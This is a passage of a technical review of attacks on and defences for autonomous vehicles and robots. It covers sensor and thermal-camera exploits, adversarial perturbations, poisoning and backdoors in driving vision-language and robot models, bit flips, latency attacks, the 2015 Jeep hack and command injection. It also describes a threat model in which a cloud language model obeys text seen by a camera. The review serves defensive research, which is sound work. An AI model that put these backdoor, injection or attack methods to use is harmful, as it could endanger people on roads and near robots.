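These percentages overstate how much the pictures darkened. On the Wyze, a home security camera, median brightness was 11.2 with no added light, 68.2 under steady light and 9.0 under pulsed light. The scene with no added light was already 84 per cent darker than the scene under steady light, so it would also have counted as extreme darkening. Pulsing the light mostly prevented the brightening that steady light caused, and left the picture only slightly darker than it was with no added light. The camera switched on its own spotlight or infrared lamp in all ten trials with pulsed light and in none of the twenty control trials, which is more convincing evidence that the timing mattered.

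The camera without HDR complicates the explanation. Few of its frames became 80 per cent darker, but 27 to 30 per cent lost at least half their brightness relative to the comparison frames. Pulsed light can evidently disrupt a camera by means other than HDR, perhaps through its automatic exposure. Domeke and colleagues acknowledge this and base their HDR explanation on the more extreme darkening in the iPhone and the Wyze.

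The effect also needs darkness and a short distance. In simulated daylight, brightness changed by less than about 8 per cent even at the closest settings. On the iPhone, the response at 8 metres was about a fifth of what it was at 2 metres, and ordinary room light nearly removed it.

The test with a car also used favourable conditions, with the vehicle parked and the lamp 3 metres in front of the camera. OpenPilot normally displayed a green path on an empty road and a red one when an object was in the way, but under pulsed light it displayed neither. In 23 per cent of the frames, the area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness, while a speed-limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter and the picture filled with glare. The test had no steady-light control, so ordinary glare could explain some or all of these effects.

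The two studies suggest that HDR helps against steady glare over part of the picture, unless the glare overloads even the shortest exposure, because HDR cannot recover detail that no exposure captured. If the light changes between exposures, the attack can take effect when the exposures are merged. Some newer sensors capture bright and dark detail at the same moment instead of in sequence, and Domeke and colleagues don't expect their attack to transfer directly to these. If so, the type of HDR would matter more than whether a camera has it, but neither study compared the two types under the same light.

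Their defence, which discards an inconsistent exposure before the merge, identified the corrupted exposure in all 756 simulated night scenes and never rejected a clean one. The typical error in brightness fell from 60 to 13 per cent. However, the corruption was always in the long exposure. The prototype also added 109 milliseconds per picture, more than three times the interval between frames at 30 frames a second, though the researchers hadn't optimised it. On a road, flickering lamps and sudden changes in light could make exposures disagree without any attack.

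### The cable between camera and computer

An attacker can replace the sensor's digital picture on its way to the computer. Kühr and colleagues found one study of this attack, in which researchers connected to the link and inserted manipulated image data. This gives more control than attacks with light, because the attacker can in principle supply any picture. But it required several purpose-built devices, a team of experts and direct access to the wiring.

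Kühr and colleagues found no countermeasure that directly addressed this attack. Cryptography is the natural candidate, since a computer could reject any frame without a valid signature from the camera.

An attacker can do damage by delaying sensor data in transit, without changing any pixels. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues delayed data on the vehicle's internal network so that the fusion software combined camera and lidar data from different moments. The same object can then appear in different places in the two sensors' data. The researchers found that even subtle misalignments severely degraded perception.

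### Image processing and scaling

Each manufacturer's image signal processor treats raw data differently. One study in the review by Kühr and colleagues used these differences to make attacks that work only on specific processors. Another used them for defence by passing the raw image through alternative processing steps, which weakened patterns designed to deceive the model.

Yan and colleagues came across two more weaknesses while testing lasers. White balance removes colour casts, so a coloured stripe in one part of the picture can make the camera change the colours everywhere else. Moving stripes can also disrupt the autofocus, which then blurs the background while it searches for focus. The researchers thought the colour change might be too slight to use, and built their attack on the stripe itself.

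Scaling is better understood because it is simple arithmetic. Suppose software shrinks a picture from 2,240 by 2,240 pixels to 224 by 224. The simplest method keeps one pixel from each block of 100. Anyone who controls that 1 per cent of the pixels controls the model's entire input, while a person looking at the full-size picture may notice nothing. A method that averages all 100 pixels gives each one only 1 per cent of the weight, which makes the attack much harder.

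Two of the three scaling attacks that Kühr and colleagues rated require an attacker who can already alter images inside the software. The third is carried out in the physical world, from less than a metre away. This attack is much harder on a moving vehicle, because the pattern would have to line up with individual sensor pixels in frame after frame.

### Heat and thermal cameras

Thermal cameras record the heat that people, animals and engines give off, and some vehicles and drones carry them for use at night or in fog. In *The Heat is On*, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026) found three weaknesses in how these cameras form a picture. An attacker can exploit each one with a heat source in the scene, without touching the vehicle.

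The first concerns contrast. The sensor distinguishes thousands of levels of heat, but the finished picture typically has only 256 shades. Cameras normally use a method that preserves detail in the most common range of temperatures. In scenes with very varied temperatures, though, it can turn into a simple linear scale:

shade = 255 × α × (I − I_min) / (I_max − I_min)

I is the reading at one pixel, I_min and I_max are the lowest and highest readings in the picture, and α is a constant that depends on the camera. If α is 1 and the readings run from 100 to 200, a pedestrian who measures 180 gets shade 204, which is bright. If a hot object raises the maximum to 900, the same pedestrian gets about 26 and nearly vanishes into the background.

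The hot object can be anywhere in view because it changes the brightness scale of the whole picture. In the laboratory, a heat source 2 metres from the camera reduced a pedestrian's brightness by 91 per cent, and one 20 metres away reduced it by half. At one typical setting, between 19 and 61 per cent of the scenes in three public collections met the condition for linear scaling, so an ordinary hot object might cause the same problem by accident.

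The researchers added this effect to recorded road scenes and tested three object detectors. The detectors' scores for finding pedestrians, on a standard scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.30, 0.35 and 0.73 to below 0.1. Two of the detectors were already fairly poor at finding pedestrians without the attack. Systems that combined thermal and ordinary images also lost 45 per cent of their score, so a second camera gave only limited protection.

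The second weakness is in the thermal camera's calibration. Pixel readings drift as the camera warms up, so every few minutes the camera estimates the error at each pixel and subtracts it from later pictures. If a hot object stays in view during calibration, its heat becomes part of that estimate. The camera keeps subtracting this heat after the object has gone, which leaves a false shape in the picture until the next calibration. An attacker could therefore be gone by the time the vehicle reacts. In the laboratory test, however, the heat source was only half a metre from the camera.

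The third is lens flare. In an ordinary camera, a ghost usually takes the shape of the lens opening, but in a thermal camera it can keep the shape of the heat source. The ghost appears opposite the source across the picture's optical centre. If the centre is at (320, 256) and the source at (500, 300), the ghost is at (140, 212). This might help a defender too, since software could check whether a suspicious shape has a hot object opposite it.

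Bhupathiraju and colleagues also tested the attacks outside the laboratory, in driving tests at up to 40 kilometres an hour. Detectors missed pedestrians in up to 100 per cent of cases and reported false obstacles in up to 91 per cent. These are maximum rates, but they are better evidence about moving vehicles than the parked-car test of pulsed light. The researchers' changes to the signal processing reduced the loss in detection score from 50 to 4 per cent and removed all the false shapes in their outdoor scenes.

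### Whether the gaps found in 2024 remain

In 2024, Kühr and colleagues pointed out that every camera pipeline includes an image signal processor, yet few security researchers had studied it. Researchers have since given it more attention. Domeke and colleagues treat the merging of exposures as part of this processing, and the contrast and calibration steps in a thermal camera do a comparable job. But Domeke and colleagues and the thermal camera researchers worked mainly with closed commercial cameras, so they had to infer from the finished picture what had gone wrong inside the camera. Kühr and colleagues built an open test system for about 70 dollars that saves the same exposure before and after the processor, which would show directly where an error first appears.

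They also found no attack or defence that considered the colour filter. This gap seems to remain, since Domeke and colleagues did not compare filters and thermal cameras don't use them. The laser experiments suggest that the filter is worth studying, because it determines which colours a laser adds to the picture. Many car cameras replace some of the coloured elements with clear ones to collect more light. A clear element responds to every colour, so a red laser might brighten the stripe more than it reddens it, and the software might then read the traffic light differently.

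## Software experiments on the model's input and on the model itself

An attacker who has already broken into a vehicle's software can alter the pixels just before they reach an intact model, or alter the model so that it misreads a correct image. Neither requires a physical tool such as a lamp or sticker. Either change can also slow the software so much that its results arrive too late to be useful. Researchers often call all of these "adversarial attacks", but each requires different access, and a defence against one may not stop another.

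### Small changes to a correct image

An *adversarial perturbation* is a change to the model's input that an attacker chooses, within a fixed bound, to increase the model's error. A common bound lets each colour value change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which people rarely notice.

Two standard ways to find such a change are the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) and Projected Gradient Descent (PGD). Both use the gradient, which indicates for every pixel value whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the model's error. FGSM moves every value once, by the whole bound ε, in the harmful direction:

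x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of the error at x)

PGD takes many smaller steps, recalculating the gradient after each one and bringing any value that has left the bound back within it. It usually finds a more harmful change because the harmful direction shifts as the image changes.

Computing each gradient takes a forward and a backward pass through the network. If that takes 10 milliseconds, FGSM finishes well before a camera at 30 frames a second delivers its next frame. PGD with 40 steps takes 400 milliseconds, during which 12 more frames arrive. An attacker can instead compute one universal perturbation in advance and add it to every frame. This takes almost no computing time during the drive, but the effect is generally weaker because the perturbation isn't fitted to any particular image.

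Such small changes can matter because they all push the model's output in the same direction. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. In a simple model that adds these values with weights that differ only in sign, a perturbation that follows those signs shifts the total about 388 times (the square root of 150,528) as far as random noise of the same size typically does, because random changes mostly cancel out. Real networks are more complex, but they also react differently to random noise than to chosen perturbations. In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) checked this on only six frames, using a detector that found 7.5 objects per frame in unaltered pictures. With two kinds of random noise it found 7.3 and 7.7, and with a perturbation of the same size, chosen to create false objects, it found 10.5.

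These tests assume that the attacker has access to the software before the attack begins. Calculating a gradient normally requires the model's parameters, and altering individual pixels requires control of something between the sensor and the model, such as the camera driver, the image link or the scaling step. Researchers set a small limit on pixel changes to measure how badly a model can fail when its input barely changes. The limit is not a realistic constraint on attackers, since anyone with that much control could often replace the whole image.

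PGD is a search and may miss the most harmful change, so a model that withstands it is not necessarily safe. A digital test also cannot show whether anyone could deliver the input from outside the vehicle. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety2Drive*, a library of simulated driving scenarios, consider pixel-by-pixel changes infeasible in the physical world, where attackers have to use patches or camouflage. They also tested ordinary disturbances, and simulated snow cut one camera detector's score from 0.883 to 0.072 in a scene where a pedestrian suddenly crosses the road.

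### Poisoned data and hidden triggers

An attacker who poisons the training data makes the model learn incorrect behavior without changing the training process. If the poisoning lowers overall accuracy, the developer will probably notice during testing. A backdoor can escape that testing because the test data are unlikely to contain its trigger. Evaluating a backdoor therefore requires measuring at least the model's performance on clean inputs and the attacker's success rate when the trigger is present.

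Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, tested a backdoor in two vision-language models that answer questions about recorded road scenes. The trigger combined graffiti on a wall in the picture with a question in a language other than English, the language of the driving data. They poisoned between 2.5 and 10 per cent of the training examples. On average, the attacker's answer appeared in 86.67 per cent of triggered cases with the smaller model and 90 per cent with the larger one. The false activation rate averaged at most 0.19 per cent. The poisoned models scored better than the originals on most measures for clean questions, so a developer who checked only for a loss of quality would have missed the backdoor.

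No vehicle moved in these tests, and the researchers added the graffiti with an image generator instead of painting a wall. The double trigger also limits who could use the backdoor, because a person at the roadside can paint graffiti but cannot influence the language in which someone questions the car.

Other recent backdoors react to events instead of marks. *BadDreamer* (2026) describes a backdoor in a world model, a network that predicts the next few frames of video so that a planner can prepare for them. The trigger makes the model leave a rider out of the predicted frames, and the planner may then treat the road as clear. The future frames in the poisoned training clips are unaltered footage, so inspecting those frames alone would not reveal the poisoning. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) uses a particular pattern of movement by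 other cars as the trigger and tests it on five end-to-end driving agents. Simple versions often reacted to ordinary traffic, and suppressing these false activations required additional training.

Attacks on robots show the physical result more directly, because vision-language-action (VLA) models turn images and instructions straight into movements. *AttackVLA* (2025) poisons 4 per cent of the training data to plant a backdoor that is meant to make a robot arm carry out a whole sequence of actions chosen by the attacker. It includes some attacks on a physical robot as well as simulated ones.

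### Altered weights

An attacker can also change a model after training. The computer stores the network's weights, the numbers it has learned, as bits in memory. In a common 16-bit format, flipping one particular bit turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768. Attackers can cause such errors with Rowhammer, which disturbs memory cells by accessing their neighbours very frequently. According to *GPUHammer* (2025), a single bit flip in a graphics card's memory cut the accuracy of image classifiers from 80 per cent to less than 0.5 per cent.

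Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, studied how flipping two bits in software could affect OpenPilot in a driving simulator. They compared flipping random bits with flipping bits chosen for their effect on the predicted path. They also compared flips at random moments with flips at dangerous ones, such as when the car was close to the vehicle in front.

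| Bits changed | Moment | Runs with an accident |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% |
| Random | Random or dangerous | 0% |
| Selected | Random | 80.5% |
| Selected | Dangerous | 85.5% |

The choice of bits accounted for nearly all of the difference in accident rate. Choosing the moment raised the rate only slightly, although it shortened the average time to a hazard from 6.5 to 3.6 seconds. *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator* (2022) also reports that changing one random weight had the least effect of the faults tested, probably because a network has so many weights. Random testing can therefore greatly overstate a model's safety against an attacker who knows which bits matter.

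Zhao and colleagues chose pairs of bits because common error-correcting memory can repair one wrong bit in a block but not two. It can still detect two errors in the same block, and it can repair them if they are in different blocks. The results therefore apply best to a computer that lacks this memory or does not act on the errors it detects.

VLA models are also sensitive to bit flips. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), one to five selected flips reduced success in simulated tasks to zero. *FlipVLA* (2026) describes a less conspicuous attack that uses bit flips to plant a backdoor without poisoned training data. In one test, the altered model completed 98 per cent of its tasks without the trigger and 9.9 per cent with it. Across eight combinations of model and task set, success without the trigger fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. Random flips, by contrast,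 stopped the model from completing any task, which an operator would notice immediately.

These attacks are difficult to carry out on a real machine. Rowhammer works only on certain memory cells, which differ from chip to chip, so the attacker has to find them and then get the right part of the model stored there. Most earlier attacks on compressed models also required the attacker to know the exact weights. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) describes an attack that doesn't require the weights but still has to disturb the right memory.

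### Tampered updates

Federated learning lets developers improve a shared model without collecting the vehicles' recordings. Each vehicle trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a server, which combines them. An attacker who controls some of the vehicles can send harmful changes without access to the developer's own data.

In *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Garg, Jönsson and colleagues (2024) tested poisoning attacks on a shared model that predicts the paths of vehicles. One attack gradually made the model worse while its updates looked harmless. Another planted a backdoor, and common defences failed to stop it. The server that combines the updates cannot easily tell whether an unusual one comes from an attacker or from an uncompromised car that drives on unusual roads.

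### Why more objects mean more delay

An attacker can cause delay by altering either the image or the model. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews examples of both, including a Rowhammer attack that slowed object detection by up to 71.6 milliseconds with 31 bit flips. These attacks all give some stage of the software more work than usual.

A typical detector's network performs the same number of calculations for every image, but the amount of processing afterward depends on what the network finds. Many detectors propose several overlapping boxes for each object and then compare the boxes in pairs to remove duplicates, a step called non-maximum suppression (NMS). A hundred boxes form 4,950 pairs, while 20,000 form about 200 million.

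The tracker then compares each detected object with each object it already follows, so 20 of each require 400 comparisons. It also keeps an object in memory for a while after the object is no longer detected, so that a pedestrian who walks behind a van is not treated as a new person on the other side. An attacker can fill this memory with false objects. Suppose the software accepts at most 100 detections per frame and keeps lost objects for 30 frames. If the false objects keep changing, the tracker could accumulate about 3,000 of them and need 300,000 comparisons per frame, even though the detector stays within its limit.

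### Delays on screen and in projected light

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SlowTrack*, were the first to target this accumulation in the tracker. They assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, but not of the tracker's settings. With one common tracker and graphics card, processing a frame took 1,082 milliseconds under attack, compared with about 21 normally. Phantom Sponges and *Overload* (2023), two earlier attacks that target only detection, reached 199 and 411 milliseconds on the same equipment. In simulated traffic, the car crashed in 95 per cent of 80 runs with SlowTrack's delays. The crash rate was 20 per cent with Phantom Sponges, 41 per cent with Overload and zero without an attack.

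In *SlowPerception*, the same group (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tried to produce the delay with light. They projected patterns onto surfaces in two car-park scenes, filmed them from a vehicle's point of view and processed the videos on three computers. The average delay was 2.5 seconds, compared with 8.26 seconds when they inserted the patterns digitally into recorded road scenes, where normal processing took 0.037 seconds. The videos differed, so the figures are not a clean comparison, but using real light clearly weakened the attack. It weakened SlowTrack more, which caused an average delay of only 0.28 seconds when the researchers adapted it for the projector.

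In simulators, the delay caused by SlowPerception led to a collision or a missed stop sign in 58 of 60 runs. The paper's text reports a success rate of 0 per cent for both older attacks, but its results show that SlowTrack, one of the two, succeeded in two of ten runs at the highest speed in the stop-sign test.

Both studies measured the delay and then entered it into the simulator. The simulated cars therefore received late information about real objects, without the false objects that had caused the delay. On the road, the attack would also make the information wrong. In a later retest cited in the survey by Gu and colleagues, SlowTrack cut a standard tracking score, on which 100 is perfect, from 57.19 to 1.08. The crash rates show how dangerous a long delay is, but they don't include the attack's other effects on a vehicle.

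Later work has been sceptical about attacks on detection alone. The same survey describes how Monteuuis and colleagues retested four such attacks, including Phantom Sponges and Overload, on 15 versions of one detector family. The attacks did not transfer between versions or model sizes, and universal patches made for one driving dataset failed on another. They also concluded that, when a graphics processor performs NMS, an attacker cannot create enough boxes to cause a delay of even 100 milliseconds. They based that conclusion on separate timing measurements, and they did not retest SlowTrack or SlowPerception.

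SlowPerception has a similar weakness. A pattern designed for one detector delayed it by 4.1 seconds, but two other versions of the detector still finished within 0.03 seconds. Designing a pattern against several detectors at once helped, though it caused long delays only on those detectors. An attacker would therefore still need to know roughly which detector the car uses.

Some newer detectors avoid NMS. In the TrackFlood tests, Gu and colleagues found that these detectors ran in constant time, but the tracker could still be slowed. Small universal perturbations increased total processing time by 9 to 47 per cent with one widely used tracker, and every frame still met a 33-millisecond deadline. Perturbations four times as large made another tracker's pipeline up to 13.5 times slower, and every frame missed the deadline. Long delays are therefore possible with current designs, but they may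 require perturbations that people would notice.

### Protecting the model

In adversarial training, developers add perturbed images to the training data together with the correct answers. This makes training much slower, because they must compute new attacks as the model changes, and it usually lowers accuracy somewhat on normal images. The finished model need not run slower. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) reports that a detector trained to resist latency attacks took 19.0 milliseconds for a normal frame on a laptop, compared with 19.4 for the standard version. This training protects the detector but does not limit what accumulates in the tracker.

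A digital signature lets a vehicle check that a model file is exactly the one the developer released. The check takes little computation, but the developer has to keep the signing key safe for as long as the vehicles are in use. Signature checks stop a forged update but not a model that an attacker poisoned before release. A check at start-up also misses bits that flip in memory later. To address this, the computer can repeat the check while the vehicle is driving, which takes extra computation, or protect only the most sensitive weights. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that protecting 3.1 per cent of the weights preserved success in simulated robot tasks through 100 bit flips.

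Developers can defend against poisoning with data provenance, a record of where each training example came from and who has changed it. If they discover a backdoor, they can use the record to help find other examples from the same source. Maintaining the record for very large collections takes work, and developers may have to give up useful data whose origin nobody knows. Provenance cannot establish that an example is harmless, since a trusted supplier may have passed on poisoned data unknowingly. It is also hard to combine with federated learning, where the recordings stay in the vehicles.

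### Limiting the work

Software can stay responsive under attack if it limits the number of objects it processes, but it has to apply the limit before the time-consuming step. Capping the number of boxes that leave non-maximum suppression (NMS) does not shorten NMS, and capping detections per frame does not stop them from accumulating in the tracker across frames.

Limiting the number of detections per frame can also remove real objects. In the TrackFlood tests, a limit of ten reduced one pipeline's slowdown from 8 per cent to 1 per cent, but kept only 42 per cent of the detections in normal scenes. That is too large a loss to prevent such a small delay. A higher limit would discard fewer detections but offer less protection.

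In *TrackShield*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) place the limits inside the tracker and add a monitor that deletes suspicious new objects. They tested this combination against SlowTrack on a small computer of the kind used in vehicles and robots.

| | Normal, no defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in the tracker's memory | 20.5 | 1,677.7 | 1.8 |
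| Tracking time per frame | 3.27 ms | 139.90 ms | 6.27 ms |
| Frames that took over 50 ms in total | 0% | 100% | 0.7% |

In normal use, TrackShield takes about 1 millisecond per frame and lowers the tracking score from 57.57 to 56.51. Tracking suffers much more during an attack, because a lasting alarm makes the software delete every newly tracked object. The tracker then keeps fewer than two objects in a scene that normally has about 20. The software would delete a real pedestrian who stepped into view, as well as the false objects. TrackShield therefore restores the timing but not the accuracy, and the researchers did not test it against an attacker who had adapted to it.

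The software can limit the delay with a deadline, without having to distinguish real objects from false ones. If a frame takes too long to process, the software abandons it and uses the last complete result. This works for an occasional slow frame, but if slow frames continue, that result soon becomes too old to drive on. The vehicle then has to slow down or stop, which may be the attacker's goal.

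## Demonstrations and threat models for the output channel and the actuators

A vehicle can go the wrong way even when its driving model receives a true image and produces the right result on time. The result passes through more software, at least one network and several small computers before anything moves, and an attacker can change it at any of them.

### From the model's result to the wheels

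A model might output a steering angle of 4 degrees to the left, which goes to the controller after post-processing. In many robots and experimental vehicles, software modules exchange such values through *middleware*, a shared messaging layer such as ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2). One module publishes messages under a topic, and every module that subscribes to the topic receives them.

The controller then sends a command over the vehicle's internal network to an *electronic control unit* (ECU), a small computer responsible for one function, such as the power steering or the brakes. The ECU drives a motor with an electrical signal, and the wheels turn. *ConFIDe*, by Rahman and Akkaya, describes how a drone's controller compares the desired state with the sensor data and translates the difference into pulses for the motors.

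Components near the end of this chain have less information to check a command against. A planner can compare a path with a map, but a steering ECU receives little more than a number and perhaps the car's speed, and a motor receives only electricity. *Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Actuator Systems* (Zhang, 2022) calls an actuator a "dumb device" because it cannot check where its control signal came from.

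### Why classic vehicle networks carry no proof of the sender

Most cars connect their ECUs with a Controller Area Network (CAN), a design from the 1980s. The units share a pair of wires, called a bus, and every unit on the bus receives every message. Each message starts with an identifier for the kind of information it contains, but nothing in it proves which unit sent it. A steering ECU therefore reacts to any message with the right identifier and format.

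This was reasonable at the time, because all the units came with the car and outsiders could not easily reach the wires. A classic CAN message also carries at most eight bytes of data, and the ECUs had little computing power to spare for cryptography.

Many messages include a counter and a checksum, a number calculated from the rest of the message. *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) reports both in a Jeep's steering commands. These fields help the receiver detect lost or garbled messages, but anyone who knows the calculation can give a false message a valid checksum.

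For a long time, attackers could not control a car's steering through the bus because the steering unit did not need to accept commands from it. In 2010, researchers from two American universities injected messages that stopped a car's engine and affected its brakes. Valasek and Miller later controlled the steering of a Ford and a Toyota as well, because newer cars had automatic parking and lane keeping, which send steering commands over the bus. These driver assistance features therefore let an attacker steer a car without deceiving a camera.

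### The 2015 Jeep demonstration

Carmakers objected that these attacks required physical access to the car. To test this, Valasek and Miller bought a 2014 Jeep Cherokee and broke into its radio remotely, without altering the car beforehand. The radio was connected to both of the Jeep's CAN buses, one of which also linked the forward camera, the power steering and the brakes. The radio's main processor could not send messages on the buses by itself, so the researchers also had to reprogram a second chip.

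The FBI's *Motor Vehicles Increasingly Vulnerable to Remote Exploits* reports that researchers could shut down the engine, disable the brakes and turn the steering wheel at 5 to 10 miles an hour (8 to 16 kilometres an hour), so the results don't show remote steering at motorway speed. At any speed, the researchers could operate the door locks and turn signals and change the rev counter. The attack worked from up to about 30 metres away over Wi-Fi, and from anywhere in the carrier's nationwide coverage over the mobile network.

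Valasek and Miller first reported a weakness to the manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, in October 2014. The company released a software update on 16 July 2015, five days before the magazine *Wired* published the story. The mobile carrier then blocked the connection the attack used, on 22 July according to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2015), or on 24 July according to the researchers. Fiat Chrysler also recalled about 1.4 million vehicles, because the carrier's block did not stop attacks from close range. *Radio software security vulnerabilities* (2015), an August recall notice, covers another 7,810 Jeeps with similar flaws.

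After the update, the car no longer accepted incoming internet connections. About a year after the recall, NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2016) listed 1,134,759 of 1,416,709 vehicles (80 per cent) as repaired. But new radio software cannot make a steering unit check who sent a command, so anyone who found another way onto the same bus could probably still have steered the car.

The demonstration settled the argument about physical access, because it showed a complete path from the mobile network to the steering of a car as sold. It does not show how often anyone uses such a path. When NHTSA opened its inquiry, it had no complaints, crashes or injuries on file, only the researchers' demonstration. The Christian Science Monitor's *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4 million Dodge, Jeep, Ram vehicles over hacking concerns* reports that the company said no unauthorised remote hack of its vehicles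 had ever occurred in the real world. The Jeep also does not represent the average car, because Valasek and Miller had compared the designs of many vehicles and picked one of the three that looked most promising to attack.

### A later case in robot software

Robots have a similar problem in their middleware. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots and vehicles that use AI, describes how an unauthorised program could join a robot's messaging network and publish a false speed command without affecting the model that plans the robot's movements.

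ROS 2's security tools, SROS2, authenticate programs, encrypt their messages and control which topics each program may use. Deng and colleagues found vulnerabilities in SROS2, and the maintainers acknowledged and mitigated them. The robot's builder must still set the access rules correctly. If the rules are too permissive, a program that should only record data could send commands to the motors with valid credentials.

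Some disclosures show only the first part of an attack path. In 2023, SecurityWeek reported on laboratory tests in which the security company IOActive used electromagnetic pulses to corrupt a drone's memory during a software update. The researchers had physical access to the drone and had not yet developed an attack that gave them full control of it.

### Malware that leaves the command network alone

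In *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* (2020), Jha, Cui and colleagues assumed that the CAN bus was encrypted and studied what malware could do with access to the camera feed instead. They attacked Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, in a simulator with two cameras and a lidar. The malware changes pixels so that a pedestrian or another car appears to move in a different direction. The planner and controller still work correctly, but they respond to the false movement.

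In the original paper, the malware alters the image, which then causes wrong perception results, although Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues describe it as altering the results themselves. Jha and colleagues add that an attacker with access to the driving software could shift the detected positions directly, which would remove one of the constraints on the attack.

Tracking software normally smooths out the detector's errors with a Kalman filter, which combines a prediction of an object's movement with each new measurement. The filter is designed for errors that average out to zero. If 16 measurements are each off by about 10 centimetres, their average is typically off by only 2.5 centimetres when the errors are in random directions, but by about 10 when they are all in the same direction. The malware exploited this by always shifting the object in the same direction, while keeping each shift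 within the detector's usual error.

| Attack | Emergency braking | "Accidents" |
|---|---|---|
| Random object, moment and duration | 3 of 131 runs (2.3%) | 0 of 131 (0%) |
| Suitable object, random moment and duration | 230 of 851 (27.0%) | 29 of 568 (5.1%) |
| Suitable object, chosen moment and duration | 640 of 851 (75.2%) | 299 of 568 (52.6%) |

The second row is a fairer comparison because the first used a different traffic scenario. Choosing the moment and duration made accidents about ten times as frequent. Choosing the moment made little difference in the bit-flip study by Zhao and colleagues, perhaps because a flipped bit stays flipped, whereas this malware typically acted for only about one to four seconds.

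Jha and colleagues counted an accident whenever the car had less than 4 metres to spare beyond its stopping distance, because the simulator halted at closer range. Some of the runs they counted might have ended as near misses.

Attacks that hid a real danger succeeded in 83 per cent of runs with pedestrians and 22 per cent of runs with vehicles. (The paper's summary gives 84.1 and 31.7 per cent, which are the rates for the more successful of two attacks in each case.) The researchers attribute the difference to the lidar, which detected vehicles at distances where it missed pedestrians. An independent measurement seems to have given some protection where it was available. Encrypting the CAN bus would not have helped, because the car's own controller sent the false commands.

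An attacker can also plant a backdoor in the controller itself. In *BADControl*, Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues did this to a low-level controller by poisoning operational data. A particular driving manoeuvre or a patch on the road can trigger the backdoor.

### Interference on the wire to the motor

The last stretch of wire before an actuator can pick up electromagnetic signals, just as the circuits inside a camera can. Many actuators receive their commands by pulse width modulation (PWM), in which the length of each pulse indicates a speed or an angle. Interference that changes the apparent length of the pulses changes the command the actuator receives, even though the controller sent the right one.

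Dayanıklı, Sinha and colleagues, in *Physical-Layer Attacks Against Pulse Width Modulation-Controlled Actuators* (2022), tested such attacks on several kinds of motor. They could block the commands to every actuator they tried, but could take control only of servo motors from two manufacturers. (A servo motor turns to a commanded angle and holds it.) They also disturbed a drone's actuators, both indoors and in flight, and changed its flight path.

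These results show that loss of control is a more general risk than takeover. The takeover results may not apply to most small drones, which steer by changing rotor speed and have no servo-driven control surfaces. An attacker also has to get enough energy into the wires, which depends on distance and how the wires are routed.

Dayanıklı and colleagues suggest sending the commands over optical fibre, which does not pick up electromagnetic interference. Zhang proposes that the controller measure the signal on the wire and compare it with the command it sent. This can detect even very strong interference, but it does not restore control of the motor.

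### A threat model of a robot and its surroundings

A threat model is a systematic search for paths an attacker could take through a design. Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026), in *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, built one for a ground robot whose plans come from a large language model in the cloud. A nearby server turns each plan into commands and sends them to the robot by radio. The researchers diagrammed the data flows and applied STRIDE, a standard checklist of threats such as false identities, altered data and denial of service, at six points where data cross between trust zones.

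The diagram has arrows in both directions between the robot and its surroundings because the robot both observes and acts on them, so a reader can trace an attack around the whole loop. For example, the language model treats text in a camera's view as an instruction, as models did with the printed signs in *CHAI*. The server sends the resulting command to the robot, whose movement changes the scene that the cameras record next.

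Nagaraja and colleagues found that no component between the user and the robot independently checks whether a plan is safe. The server does not even check that a commanded speed is within safe limits. Authentication on the radio link would not help, because the unsafe command comes from the authorised server.

An attacker could replay a command over the radio link that was safe when first sent but no longer is. Jamming the link could leave the robot repeating its last action indefinitely if it has no fail-safe. The attacker could also alter the robot's reports so that the server plans the next step as though a failed manoeuvre had succeeded.

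The study did not include tests on a physical robot. Each of its three attack chains draws on at least one published attack, which makes them plausible, but a threat model does not estimate how often they would occur. It is also limited to the attack paths in its diagram. This diagram shows the robot as a single unit, so it omits the wires between the controller and motors, as well as the interference that Dayanıklı and colleagues demonstrated.

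Evidence of how often these attacks occur would have to come from incident records, which may be unreliable under this threat model because none of the components keeps a log that reveals tampering. After an accident, investigators could not establish whether the operator, the language model, a sensor or an altered message had caused the movement.

### Defences when the image and the model are correct

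An attack on the output channel leaves the camera image accurate and the model's response to it correct, so a monitor that checks only these would find nothing wrong. Later images accurately show the vehicle off course. The attack can be visible as a difference between the movement the controller ordered and the movement that followed. Which defence works depends on where the false command arises.

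| Origin of the false command | Message authentication | Limits in the steering unit | Comparing ordered and actual movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software or controller | No effect, the sender is genuine | Restrict the command | No difference to find |
| Internal network | Rejects the command | Restrict the command | Reveals a difference |
| Wire to the motor | No effect | No effect | Reveals a difference |

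#### Authenticated messages

The sender and receiver share a secret key. The sender uses it to calculate a short code from the message and a counter, and the receiver repeats the calculation. If the code takes up three of the eight bytes in a classic CAN message, a single guess has about a one in 16.8 million chance of being right. The counter prevents an attacker from reusing an old message.

Calculating the authentication code takes time, and Feng and colleagues warn that delay can be dangerous in real-time control. An extra millisecond matters little in a chain that may take 100 milliseconds, but it is 40 per cent of the interval in a stabilising loop that runs 400 times a second. Keys also need to be specific to a purpose. For example, a steering unit should reject commands from the car radio even if they carry a valid code, because the radio has no role in steering.

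#### Bounds on commands

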